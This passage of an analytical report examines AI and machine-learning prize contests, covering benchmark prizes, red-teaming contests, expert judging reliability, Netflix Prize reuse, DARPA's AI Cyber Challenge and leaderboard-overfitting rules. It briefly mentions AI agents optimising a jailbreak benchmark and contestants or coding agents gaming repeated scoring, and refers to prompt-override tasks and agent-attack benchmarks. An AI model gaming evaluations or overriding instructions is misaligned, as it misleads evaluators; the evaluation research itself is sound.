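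A reversal doesn't mean a task is solved. McKenzie and colleagues point out that on three of the six tasks, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did well on several tasks but poorly on one that asks for a famous quotation with a different ending. On another task, where text supplied by a user is meant to override the model's instructions, the trend went the other way, with models first improving with size and then getting worse.

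Tests on the private models could show whether a trend was peculiar to GPT-3, but not whether it would continue in much larger models, because even the largest had used less than twice GPT-3's training computation. The deepfake contests had a similar limit, since their checks on hidden data were also accurate but tested something narrower than what mattered.

The contest's specific findings soon became outdated, but researchers still use its tasks as illustrations and look for failures of the same kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses two of the tasks to explain inverse scaling, although GPT-4 already scored at or near 100% on both in 2023. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tried prize tasks on newer models that reason at length before answering. More reasoning rarely made the answers worse, so they had to write new tasks to find such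 failures. In one, a model is told about an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant mathematics, and has to say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer.

### Prizes for benchmarks and discovered failures

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, took a more indirect approach with SafeBench, which paid for new ways to measure safety. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports nearly 100 submissions and eight winners, who shared $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences. Three received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. According to *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, the judging criteria included whether a benchmark clearly assesses safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, and whether it is suitably difficult. Entrants also had to include their code.

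A panel can judge a benchmark with working code more easily than a proposal, because it can run the code and see whether the benchmark is too easy or impossible for current models. The panel must still rely on opinion to decide whether progress on the benchmark would make AI safer. A model might score higher by learning only the benchmark's style of question, as may have happened when AI agents optimised a single jailbreak benchmark.

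At least one SafeBench winner was already public before it received the award. AgentDojo tests how well AI agents do their work while under attack. Invariant Labs, which developed it with ETH Zurich, says that it came out in 2024, appeared at NeurIPS that year and attracted a lot of interest. SafeBench opened in March 2024 and announced its winners in 2025. The prospect of a prize may have encouraged the developers, but the chance to publish at a leading conference is reason enough to build a benchmark. AgentDojo's popularity is therefore good evidence that the judges chose well, but weak evidence that the prize led to new work.

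Another top prize went to Cybench, whose developers also had institutional backing. A team of Stanford students built it under the guidance of three professors, according to Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a Kaggle contest to find failures in its gpt-oss-20b model, using a jury to judge submissions instead of paying for each successful break. Nils Durner, a member of a prize-winning team, reports in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* that the contest drew more than 600 submissions, that jurors from leading AI companies volunteered their time, and that 15 teams presented their work at a closing event.

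Durner's favourite project came with code and clear instructions for running the analysis, and its finding also held for another OpenAI model, o4-mini. A failure that appears in two models is less likely to be a quirk of one, and published code lets other people check it. This is encouraging evidence about one of the best entries, but it doesn't show how many of the other findings someone else could reproduce. Checking 600 entries, with two jurors each spending an hour on every entry, would take 1,200 hours, or about 30 working weeks for one person.

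### How often do experts agree?

Baig and colleagues measured how far safety researchers agree about research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

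The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. Coin flips would match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, the researchers agreed barely more often than they would have by chance, and discussion didn't help. Agreement was clearly above chance only when a researcher had discussed the proposals and was strongly confident. Of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, 65 (18%) met that standard. A prize panel can't restrict itself to those cases, because it has to decide about every entry.

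A simple model shows what 53% agreement would mean for a prize. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability p. Two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.53,

which gives p ≈ 0.62. A single judge would pick the better proposal 62% of the time, the majority of three judges 68%, and the majority of nine 78%. With 68% agreement, the figure for a single judge is 80%.

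Even this may be optimistic, because judges who share a mistaken belief make the same mistakes, which makes a larger panel less helpful. Judges can also disagree without either being mistaken. Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions and traced 21% of disagreements to different views about how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count, and another 23% to different expectations about the world, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. More careful reading wouldn't settle either kind, though it might have prevented the 17% that arose because one researcher had misread the proposal.

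However, these proposals were probably harder to tell apart than typical contest entries, because the same model wrote all of them and Baig and colleagues had already filtered out weaker ones. Judges in an open contest also see plainly confused entries, and probably agree about most of those. When two scores differed by at least two points and the researcher was strongly confident, agreement after discussion rose to 83%, though in only 19 comparisons. The results are therefore more worrying for choosing between finalists than for first-round sorting.

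Panels may also agree more when the question is narrower. ARC's judges had to decide whether a known counterexample would break a proposal, a more definite question than whether the proposal is good. ARC still reported many "fuzzy judgment calls" and slightly different standards in the first and second halves of its contest. It expected to have made plenty of mistakes, but had no time to correct them.

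AI models are not yet a reliable substitute for a panel. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals on which experts were likely to agree, and estimated that human researchers match the chosen answers 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the answers, and the other models' scores could be explained by chance. Reversing the order of the two proposals shifted some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

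### Prizes compared with grants

A judged prize leaves most of the financial risk with the contestants. The table shows the average amount paid per entry.

| Prize | Entries | Entries paid | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,400 |
| Inverse Scaling | 99 | 11 | about $55,000 | $560 |
| SafeBench | nearly 100 | 8 | $250,000 | about $2,500 |

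These sums may be reasonable for a written proposal that takes a few days, but not for months of experiments. Baig and colleagues modeled their proposals on human-written ones for four-month projects with one or two researchers and up to $15,000 a month for computing. Computing alone could cost $60,000, more than the top SafeBench prize. Few people can risk that much, so a prize for expensive work will mostly go to people already supported by an employer or a grant.

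The funder Open Philanthropy has supported the Forecasting Research Institute with both a prize and grants. It awarded the institute $75,000 for a completed study of how people argue about existential risk, whose results it called the best recent challenge to its own views on AI. It had already recommended two grants, totalling $6.3 million over three years, to pay for the staff and time the institute needed for future research.

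A grant also pays for partial progress, because the money comes before the result, whereas a prize does so only if the organiser plans for it. ARC did this most fully, offering money for new counterexamples and clarifications as well as for proposals, and making four awards for ideas that people had suggested before the contest began. The Inverse Scaling organisers gave first-round contestants reviews and test results so that they could improve their entries for the second round. They also gave free access to OpenAI's models to contestants who had no other funding for it, which amounted to a small grant in advance. Open Philanthropy supported the contest itself with a grant of $49,500.

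Grants also have the problem of unreliable judges. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study assessed plans, as grant panels do, so their disagreements are more direct evidence about grants than about prizes for finished benchmarks. A prize panel can at least test a benchmark or try to reproduce a failure. ARC's contest lost much of this advantage because its entries were also plans.

Participation is hard to sustain when contestants risk working for nothing. The AI Alignment Prize, which began in 2017 and paid for the best recent writing on alignment, received 40 entries in its first round and 37, 12 and 10 in the next three. Its organisers closed it in 2019. One organiser thought that few people would do good work for a chance at $5,000, and that much larger prizes would mostly attract bad entries. After hearing from contestants, the same organiser concluded that beginners need gradual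 rewards, and that a flat subsidy for study and mentoring might work better than a competition.

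## Which winning entries were put to use, and which were not?

Organisations have rarely used a winning entry as submitted. More often they have rebuilt one or two of its components, or adopted a tool from a contestant who ranked far below the winner. The best-documented case, which people often describe incorrectly, is the Netflix Prize, a scored contest on predicting film ratings.

### What Netflix used

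In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' star ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. In September 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won with an improvement of 10.06%.

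Netflix never put the winning entry into service, but it did use two algorithms from an earlier stage of the contest, according to a company statement quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*. The article's headline is accurate about the final entry, but it contributes to the common belief that Netflix used nothing from the contest.

Amatriain and Basilico, two Netflix engineers, explain in *Netflix Recommendations* (2012) that the first annual Progress Prize went to a team that had improved on Cinematch by 8.43%. The team had worked for more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms, and it gave Netflix the source code. Netflix picked the two best-performing algorithms. One was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match.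 The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple kind of neural network.

The first three percentages below follow from the errors that Amatriain and Basilico report.

| Predictor | Algorithms | Improvement over Cinematch |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1 | about 5.6% |
| Matrix factorisation | 1 | about 6.4% |
| Blend of these two | 2 | about 7.6% |
| Progress Prize entry, 2007 | 107 | 8.43% |
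| Grand Prize entry, 2009 | hundreds | 10.06% |

Two algorithms therefore gave about nine-tenths of the improvement that all 107 gave together, and three-quarters of the improvement that later won the million dollars. Even these two needed more work, because the team had built them for 100 million ratings, while Netflix had over 5 billion, and they couldn't adapt as customers added new ratings. Netflix solved both problems, and algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings there in 2015.

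Netflix also tested some of the final entry's new methods on stored data, but Amatriain and Basilico write that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort needed to deploy them. The business had also changed. People chose a DVD days before they watched it, and Netflix learned nothing while they watched. Once it began streaming films in 2007, it could see what people started and whether they finished. Its main task became choosing which titles to show and in what order, and a predicted rating was only one of many useful inputs. Netflix later replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

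Some of the contestants' accuracy would have been hard to transfer to a live system. *Discussing the Netflix Prize* (2009), a blog post from shortly before the contest ended, points out that contestants knew the date of every rating they had to predict. They could exploit patterns such as customers giving lower ratings on Wednesdays than on Fridays. A live system has to recommend a film before anyone knows when the customer will rate it.

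### Why contests favour ensembles

Both prize-winning entries were ensembles. Blending models works because their errors differ, and errors that differ partly cancel. Suppose m models have errors that average zero and have variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, divided by m²:

[mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²] / m² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m).

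The term ρσ² is error the models share, so averaging more of them never removes it. Only the rest of the variance shrinks as m grows. The table gives the variance as a multiple of σ² for two correlations. If we treat Netflix's two algorithms as equally good, their scores and the score of their blend imply a correlation of roughly 0.93.

| Models averaged | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
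| 2 | 0.750 | 0.965 |
| 10 | 0.550 | 0.937 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.931 |

The square roots of these figures can be compared with RMSE. At a correlation of 0.93, averaging two models lowers the typical error by 1.8%, and averaging ten lowers it by 3.2%. Averaging a hundred lowers it by 3.5%, so the last 90 models together add a third of a percentage point.

Adding one model to an ensemble of m lowers the variance by (1 − ρ)σ² / (m(m + 1)). The eleventh model helps only 1/55 as much as the second did, but it may take just as much compute to run. A contestant will add it anyway if the score measures accuracy alone, because a tiny gain can decide the prize. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), the winners had an RMSE of 0.856704 on the private test set and the runners-up had 0.856714. Only four decimal places counted under the rules, so the teams tied, and the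 winners got the money because they had submitted 20 minutes earlier. The runners-up, called The Ensemble, were themselves a merger of many teams. Merging teams helps for the same reason as blending models, since separate teams tend to make different errors.

Whoever runs the system sees the trade-off differently, because they have to pay for every model's computing time, wait for the slowest model, and find the fault when one of several hundred stops working.

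The winning score was still a reliable measure of accuracy. The winners had improved on Cinematch by 10.09% on the public leaderboard and 10.06% on the private test set, so they had hardly overfitted. Netflix could trust the score and still reasonably decide that the entry wasn't worth using.

### The deepfake detectors

Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge awarded prizes to five detectors, but there seems to be no public account of Facebook or any other platform regularly using any of them. Dolhansky and colleagues thought that a model trained on the contest's data could be a valuable tool for analysing suspect videos.

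That is weak evidence that nobody did, because a platform that describes its detectors makes them easier to evade. Still, there were good reasons not to rely on the winners, because they did poorly on internet videos and new kinds of fake have appeared since. The prize also paid only for the version at the deadline, not for updates.

The contest's dataset is easier to trace, since Facebook released it for download. The people in it had agreed to let Facebook alter their faces. To make it, Facebook trained 6,683 separate face-swapping models, which took 18 years of processor time spread over more than 800 graphics processors. Few university groups could have afforded that. The data may well have been more useful to other researchers than any of the winning detectors, although its face swaps are now dated too.

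### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is better documented. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran this scored contest from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a government health research agency. Teams built systems that look for security flaws in open-source software and repair them without human help. Seven teams reached the final in August 2025, and Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize.

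The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real programs. The seven systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it, so some reports use the lower figures of 77% and 61%.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted, though the sources disagree about how many. DARPA announced 18, with 11 repaired. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) counts 25, with 12 repaired. Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 possible flaws, but that some turned out not to be security problems. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, warn users to expect errors of any type while it processes a file, so they don't treat such an error as a flaw.

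DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives an average cost of about $152 per task, where a task is any single success. A success could be a proof that a flaw exists, a repair, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these, so $152 is not the average cost of fixing a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw found (54 planted and 18 real). A single system would probably cost less per flaw, because here seven teams were paying to look for the same ones. Neither average includes the two years of work that went into building the systems.

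Unlike Netflix's contest, this one rewarded some of the engineering that users need, because each system had to run unattended for about 143 hours. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and Trail of Bits came second with 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to stability. The second- and third-place systems stalled partway through, probably because the files for one large program filled about a terabyte of disk.

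Zhang and colleagues also tried standard methods on the planted flaws, one at a time and under laboratory conditions. Fuzzing, which runs a program on generated inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two general repair agents fixed 31 and 33. The researchers judged that a system that simply applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

Team Atlanta's own system was far more elaborate. The team thought any technique that made its own contribution was worth including, so it combined several independent bug-finders with eight repair agents. The resulting system was reliable only on the contest's computers.

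### Running the systems after the contest

DARPA had planned for reuse from the start. DARPA (2024) announced after the semifinal that teams had to agree to release their systems before they could accept prize money or enter the final. Four of the seven finalists published their code on the day of the results, and the other three did so later.

Seven months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found all seven systems "largely unusable" outside the teams that had built them. The systems depended on a Microsoft cloud set-up that had existed only for the contest. Running Team Atlanta's system on a new program required more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage.

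The description "largely unusable" is a little harsh. Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists three teams that had since released a standalone version and a fourth that had written a guide to running its system locally. In *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), Trail of Bits offered a laptop version with a smaller AI budget as soon as the contest ended. But it had to build that version separately, and it warned in its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* that the contest version wasn't very user-friendly.

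Chin and colleagues built a framework called OSS-CRS that runs systems like Team Atlanta's contest entry on a single machine. They moved three of the entry's bug-finders into it, which took about one, three and more than four person-days respectively. They left out a component that caused compatibility problems on other software and had produced only 1.7% of the entry's results in the contest. Netflix had made a similar choice, leaving out components that improved the contest score but weren't worth the effort of keeping.

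Running on one 32-core machine, with $50 of language-model use per campaign, the bug-finders discovered ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious, in eight projects. When Chin and colleagues wrote, maintainers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed a fourth. Each component took only a few days of work, but members of the winning team helped do it, and outsiders would probably need longer.

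The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, took over the framework in April 2026. In slides also titled *OSS-CRS*, Chin (2026) marks only two of the seven released contest systems as active, with three inactive and two archived.

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered finalists another $1.4 million to use their entries to find and fix flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database SQLite. They earned $10,000 per flaw, or $830,000 in total.

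The teams had to change their systems to do this. The contest systems had looked for planted flaws in neatly structured inputs and sent their findings to a scoring program. Now they had to find real flaws in messier inputs and write reports that people could read. Trail of Bits built an entirely new system for medical devices, because their software usually comes as binary code, which language models find much harder to process than source code.

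Operators of critical infrastructure, whom DARPA had most wanted to help, have been slow to take part. Theori, which came third, sells its system as Xint. Its researcher Tyler Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that fewer than five such operators had signed up. Some didn't understand how the system would work for them, some thought their own staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission. DARPA has remained a customer, and in September 2026 it chose Xint to look for flaws in messaging applications the military uses, according to a company announcement on Business Wire.

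The rankings in the final don't match the number of flaws found since. FuzzingBrain, which came fourth, has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, Woeste reports, and maintainers have confirmed 43 of them and fixed 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 flaws in 16 projects, and nine have been fixed. We can't conclude that FuzzingBrain is the better system, because Woeste doesn't report how much computing or human effort went into either total. But FuzzingBrain came from one of the smallest teams and consists largely of separate scripts that need little else to run. A simple design like this may lose some points in a contest but be much easier to maintain afterwards.

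A person still needs to check the repairs. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, describes a manual review of 630 AI-written patches, in which 20% to 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automatic test. Zhang and colleagues found similar mistakes in their experiments. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, without fixing the cause. The $152 doesn't include the time maintainers have to spend catching such patches.

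The contest systems may also not stay useful for long. Zhang and colleagues expect stronger language models to make simpler designs possible, and general models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos can now find serious flaws without these systems. Finalists told Cybersecurity Dive that their own tools are far cheaper to run. They may be right, but several of them make their living from this work, so they have an interest in saying so.

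### Tools and ideas that spread

XGBoost's history is almost the reverse. It spread across Kaggle although its developers finished only 45th in the Higgs contest. XGBoost builds a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. It is therefore an ensemble too, but users install it as one program and train it on their own data. Nothing in it was specific to particle physics, and because it was released early, rival teams could see for themselves that it worked.

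Nobody could have reused the Netflix winners' entry in this way, because the winners had fitted its hundreds of models, and the weights for blending them, to one set of film ratings. XGBoost's success is still imperfect evidence that contests produce useful tools. XGBoost is fast and free, so it might have spread without the Higgs contest, and its popularity on Kaggle mainly shows that it helped people win other contests.

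The ideas in an entry can also spread when nobody else can use the entry itself. Pandora, an internet radio company, had no film ratings to predict, but its technology chief, Tom Conrad, said it had benefited from looking at approaches tried in the Netflix Prize (IEEE Spectrum's *Million Dollar Netflix Prize Won*). In the AI Cyber Challenge, teams gave software projects their fuzzing harnesses, small programs that feed test inputs to the software. Woeste thinks this is probably why some projects had fixed flaws before the official reports reached them. Attack contests are useful mainly in this indirect way. Anthropic, for example, had no use for the jailbreaks themselves, but they helped it redesign its filters.

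Such borrowing is hard to count, and little has been written about what happens after contests. Most of it comes from those with a stake in the answer, such as DARPA, the finalists, and the foundation that now looks after some of their tools. Teams that abandon an entry seldom write about it. For the AI Cyber Challenge, the published totals don't show how many false reports maintainers had to read or how many hours the teams worked. DARPA's follow-on prizes paid teams up to $10,000 for each project they helped, so we don't know how much the teams would have done without the money. Amatriain and Basilico's account is unusual because it explains what the organiser decided not to use, and why.

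## Which contest rules make results more trustworthy, and at what cost?

Awarding the prize based on test data that gave contestants no feedback is the best-supported rule and one of the easiest to apply. Strong evidence also supports letting attackers in after defenders have frozen their entries. Most other rules rest on mathematics, simulations or plausible arguments, not on comparisons between real contests.

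### A final test scored once

An organiser can keep adaptive overfitting from deciding the prize by scoring the final entries once, on cases for which contestants received no feedback. The drawback is that contestants can't use those cases to improve their entries during the contest.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that tested entries on new images twice. Contestants had to detect faces that software had swapped or animated, in images damaged by noise, compression and other effects. They received 1,000 labelled images for training and could add public datasets. The organisers gave them 100 more images to check their progress, but kept the labels on a server. They released 1,000 unlabelled test images 24 hours before the deadline and accepted one submission per team. They then ran the code of the top seven teams on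 another 1,000 images that no contestant had seen, and ranked those teams by their scores, measured as AUC.

| Team (final place) | First test | Second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowReal (1st) | 0.9218 | 0.9168 | −0.005 |
| INTSIG (2nd) | 0.8901 | 0.8824 | −0.008 |
| AntInternational (3rd) | 0.9234 | 0.8691 | −0.054 |
| HCMUS-Aqua (4th) | 0.8775 | 0.8523 | −0.025 |
| acvlab (5th) | 0.8461 | 0.8007 | −0.045 |
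| Reagvis Lab (6th) | 0.8430 | 0.7934 | −0.050 |
| Hit Virlab (7th) | 0.8418 | 0.7620 | −0.080 |

The second test changed the winner. AntInternational had led by 0.0016 in AUC, which was too little to show that its entry was better, because an AUC near 0.92 on 500 genuine and 500 fake images has a standard error of about 0.009. The other six teams kept their order.

Chance is unlikely to explain the drops of 0.045 or more, but overfitting or a harder second set could. The second set may have been harder because it included one more method of faking and two more kinds of damage. If the organisers had made half of it in exactly the same way as the first, they could have told the two causes apart, as Facebook's contest did.

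Hopf and colleagues don't suspect anyone of training on the first test's images, because the ranking barely changed between the two tests, but they acknowledge that the 24-hour limit could not rule it out. At ten seconds an image, one person could label all 1,000 in under three hours. The second test removed any benefit from training on those images, but only for the seven teams it covered. The eighth-placed entry had scored 0.839 on the first test, just behind Hit Virlab, and might well have beaten Hit Virlab's 0.762 on the second.

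Allowing only one submission also prevents honest teams from correcting mistakes. A formatting error or a wrong file can waste months of work, so organisers who use this rule should provide a trial run on practice data.

### Enough test cases

With too few test cases, luck can decide the winner even if nobody has received any feedback. Suppose two detectors disagree on 6% of cases, so that one is right and the other wrong, and the better detector is more accurate by one percentage point. On n cases, they disagree about 0.06n times and the better one leads by about 0.01n. Each disagreement can go either way, much like a coin toss, so the standard error of the lead is about √(0.06n). The lead reaches two standard errors when

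0.01n = 2√(0.06n), which gives n = 4 × 0.06 / 0.01² = 2,400.

At that size, the two detectors disagree on 144 cases, and the better one is right on 84 of them and wrong on 60. *Aletheia's Quest* required detectors to process 400 transcripts. With that many, these two would disagree on 24, and a typical split of 14 to 10 would not show which one is better.

Even with 2,400 cases, the measured lead would fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because it varies from one test set to another. The organiser needs about 4,800 cases to have an 80% chance of reaching two standard errors.

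This rule hardly needs an experiment, because the calculation holds for any two detectors and any independent test cases. The drawback is the labour. If three people each spend five minutes labelling each transcript, 2,400 transcripts take 600 hours and 4,800 take 1,200.

### One hundred tasks and 10,000 scores

The ARC Prize, a machine-reasoning contest unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, used to have a small test and a lot of feedback. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An entry must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

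Four contests between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks, and the organisers reported on the order of 10,000 scores on them, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024). The true number may be higher, since the 2024 contest alone received 17,789 entries (ARC Prize, 2024), though some entries fail to run and get no score. Even if contestants had chosen 10,000 entries before seeing any feedback, Hoeffding's inequality would allow errors of up to 25 percentage points on 100 tasks.

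*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) argues that teams could also have used the scores to tune their programs to these 100 tasks, but it doesn't measure whether they did. The boosting attack would fail here because an entry gets credit only if every cell of the answer grid is right. Random grids almost always score zero, so an attacker learns nothing from them.

Other evidence is hard to interpret. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on these tasks, found that scores dropped by 10% to 20% from public to private tasks, but only 13 of the 66 papers it reviewed reported both scores. The public tasks were also generally easier, so overfitting can't account for the whole drop.

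The old test had a fault that limiting feedback would not have fixed. In 2020 the best entry solved only 20% of the hidden tasks, but between them the teams solved 49%. The teams that solved any of the tasks all used some form of brute-force program search. *ARC Prize 2024* concludes that many of the tasks reward this kind of search and therefore measure little of what the contest was meant to test.

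For ARC-AGI-2, the version released in 2025, the organisers made two hidden sets of 120 tasks each and tried to even out their difficulty. One set is used for leaderboard scores and the other for deciding prizes (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). This stopped entrants from getting feedback on the tasks that decide prizes, but it hardly increased the sample size. For an entry that solves half the tasks, the standard error fell only from 5.0 percentage points to 4.6.

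ARC Prize listed a high score of 15.42% for the team MindsAI in the 2025 contest, presumably on the leaderboard tasks. The team's final private score was 12.64%. The difference is about three tasks out of 120, which could easily be due to chance.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the following year with 91.25% on the private tasks, compared with 24.03% for the previous winner. Contestants submitted 98,208 entries to the two contests ARC Prize ran that year. On ARC-AGI-2, the leaderboard feedback came from the other 120 tasks, so contestants could not have used repeated entries to tune their systems to the tasks that decided the prize. Chen's score has a standard error of about 2.6 points, far smaller than the 67-point improvement.

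### Limited feedback

An organiser can also limit what contestants learn from their submissions, using measures such as capping the number of entries, publishing one overall score instead of many, or adopting the Ladder, a leaderboard method that shows only clear improvements. In Allouah and Duchi's experiment, which compared simulated attackers rather than people, publishing a single score roughly halved the rate of false winners.

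Limiting feedback probably helps less when the contestants are human. Kaggle gives frequent feedback, and Roelofs and colleagues still found little overfitting there. If a separate final test decides the prize, limiting feedback mainly makes the public leaderboard more believable. Limits matter much more when the same cases both provide feedback and decide the prize, or when coding agents can submit thousands of entries.

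Sparse feedback slows honest contestants too. Hopf and colleagues kept their validation set at 100 images so that contestants would gain little by labelling it. But an AUC of 0.92 on 50 genuine and 50 fake images has a standard error of almost 0.03, so contestants could hardly tell whether a small change had improved their detectors. Teams with plenty of their own labelled data are slowed less, because they can measure progress on that data.

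To enforce a cap on submissions, organisers also need to know who is submitting. In the CODS contest on industrial agents, each team was allowed 50 attempts. Patel and colleagues found that 78 of the 149 registered teams listed more than one account, because every member had to enrol separately. A cap on each account would have given larger teams more attempts.

### A new sample for every submission

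*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, run by Stanford's AI Measurement Science group from September to November 2026, gave contestants feedback after every submission but changed the test cases each time. Contestants wrote programs to predict whether a particular AI system had answered a question correctly. Each program received a description of the system and the question, and returned a probability. The organisers ran each submission on a fresh sample of up to 1,000 recorded answers that they had never released.

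The organisers scored predictions separately for each AI system using the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a program that always returns 0.5 scores 0.25.

Fresh samples make adaptive overfitting harder, because an entry that was lucky on one sample usually won't be lucky on the next. A larger pool gives more protection. If the organisers draw 1,000 answers from a pool of 5,000, each answer will be used to score about one submission in five, so repeated feedback can still leak information about it.

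A contestant can also get a better score without improving their program, by submitting it repeatedly and waiting for an easy sample. Suppose a program always predicts 80%, and the AI systems answer 80% of the questions correctly. Over 1,000 answers, its average score is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.008. The best of 20 identical submissions would score about 0.146 on average.

Comparisons between teams also become less precise. Comparing the two detectors in the earlier example required 2,400 shared cases. If both are about 90% accurate and the organiser tests them on separate samples, the comparison requires about 7,200 cases for each detector, because the organiser can no longer look only at the cases where they disagree.

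Scoring every entry on the same cases in a final round would solve both problems. Stanford AIMS scheduled a final scoring pass for the 30 November deadline, followed by a manual review of the top entries. Its retrospective could show how well earlier scores predicted the final ones.

### Running the contestants' code

When contestants submit programs instead of answers, the organiser can hide the test cases completely. This stops people from labelling the cases by hand, and it lets the organiser run the same entry on new data later, as in the NTIRE contest. It also means every entry runs in the same environment, which is important because the setup can greatly affect scores. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games, with software that kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% on the standard setup. If teams ran their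 own entries, an organiser could easily mistake a difference in setup for a difference between models.

The rule makes contests harder to enter. At CODS, 53 of 300 attempts (18%) failed because of packaging or format errors, and each failure used up part of the team's budget. Only 11 of the 149 registered teams received a full ranking. Technical trouble doesn't account for all the others, since many people sign up for contests and never start.

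Hidden cases can also leak if the programs can contact the outside world. ARC Prize cuts off the internet during scoring, which keeps its tasks secret but excludes commercial models such as GPT and Claude. Stanford AIMS let programs call models from five companies through the contestants' own accounts. In principle, a contestant could have read the hidden questions afterwards in the account's records. Programs could also request some of the labels before making predictions, and could have leaked those through the same records. The rules banned attempts to recover hidden labels, but the contest relied partly on trusting contestants to follow them.

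### Limits on computing

Computing limits stop teams from winning by buying more hardware, and they favour entries that are affordable to run. An ARC-AGI-2 entry has at most 12 hours on four modest graphics processors to solve all 240 hidden tasks. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that one 27-billion-parameter model could write about 62,000 tokens (word fragments) for each test grid in that time. That is enough for only one long attempt at each grid, although the rules allow two attempts.

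Entries that meet the limit can still be complicated. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. To make a 176-billion-parameter model fit, Frieder removed parts of it, compressed many of the remaining weights to three bits each, and adapted the software that runs it. Frieder credits the result to the combination of many such choices. Someone with larger machines could skip much of this work.

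A limit is most useful when it resembles the limits that users face. A safeguard on a busy chat service, for example, has to check every message quickly. Cadenza Labs allowed 30 minutes for 400 transcripts, or 4.5 seconds each, which would exclude detectors that are accurate but far too slow for such a service. This argument is sensible but untested, because none of these contests ran both with and without a limit to compare how useful the winners were.

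### Test data made after the deadline

Creating test cases only after entries are final prevents entrants from tuning their entries to them or accidentally training on them. The Alignment Research Center can do this with little work because a program generates its test cases. Tasks written by people can take much more work. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people attempted each task, and the organisers kept only those that at least two people solved.

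Such tests also become less useful over time. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026 is the last year an official contest will use ARC-AGI-2, and the organisers are already developing ARC-AGI-4.

New test cases can be harder than old ones even when the organiser follows the same procedure. This happened with the new ImageNet test set, although the ranking of models held. Fresh data are therefore better for choosing a winner than for measuring progress since the last contest.

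Fresh cases from the same source still don't test whether a detector works elsewhere. To test that, an organiser has to add new kinds of case, such as videos from the generators that the SAFE Challenge withheld from its leaderboard. The organiser should score these separately so that the cause of any drop in performance is clear.

### Attackers admitted after the freeze

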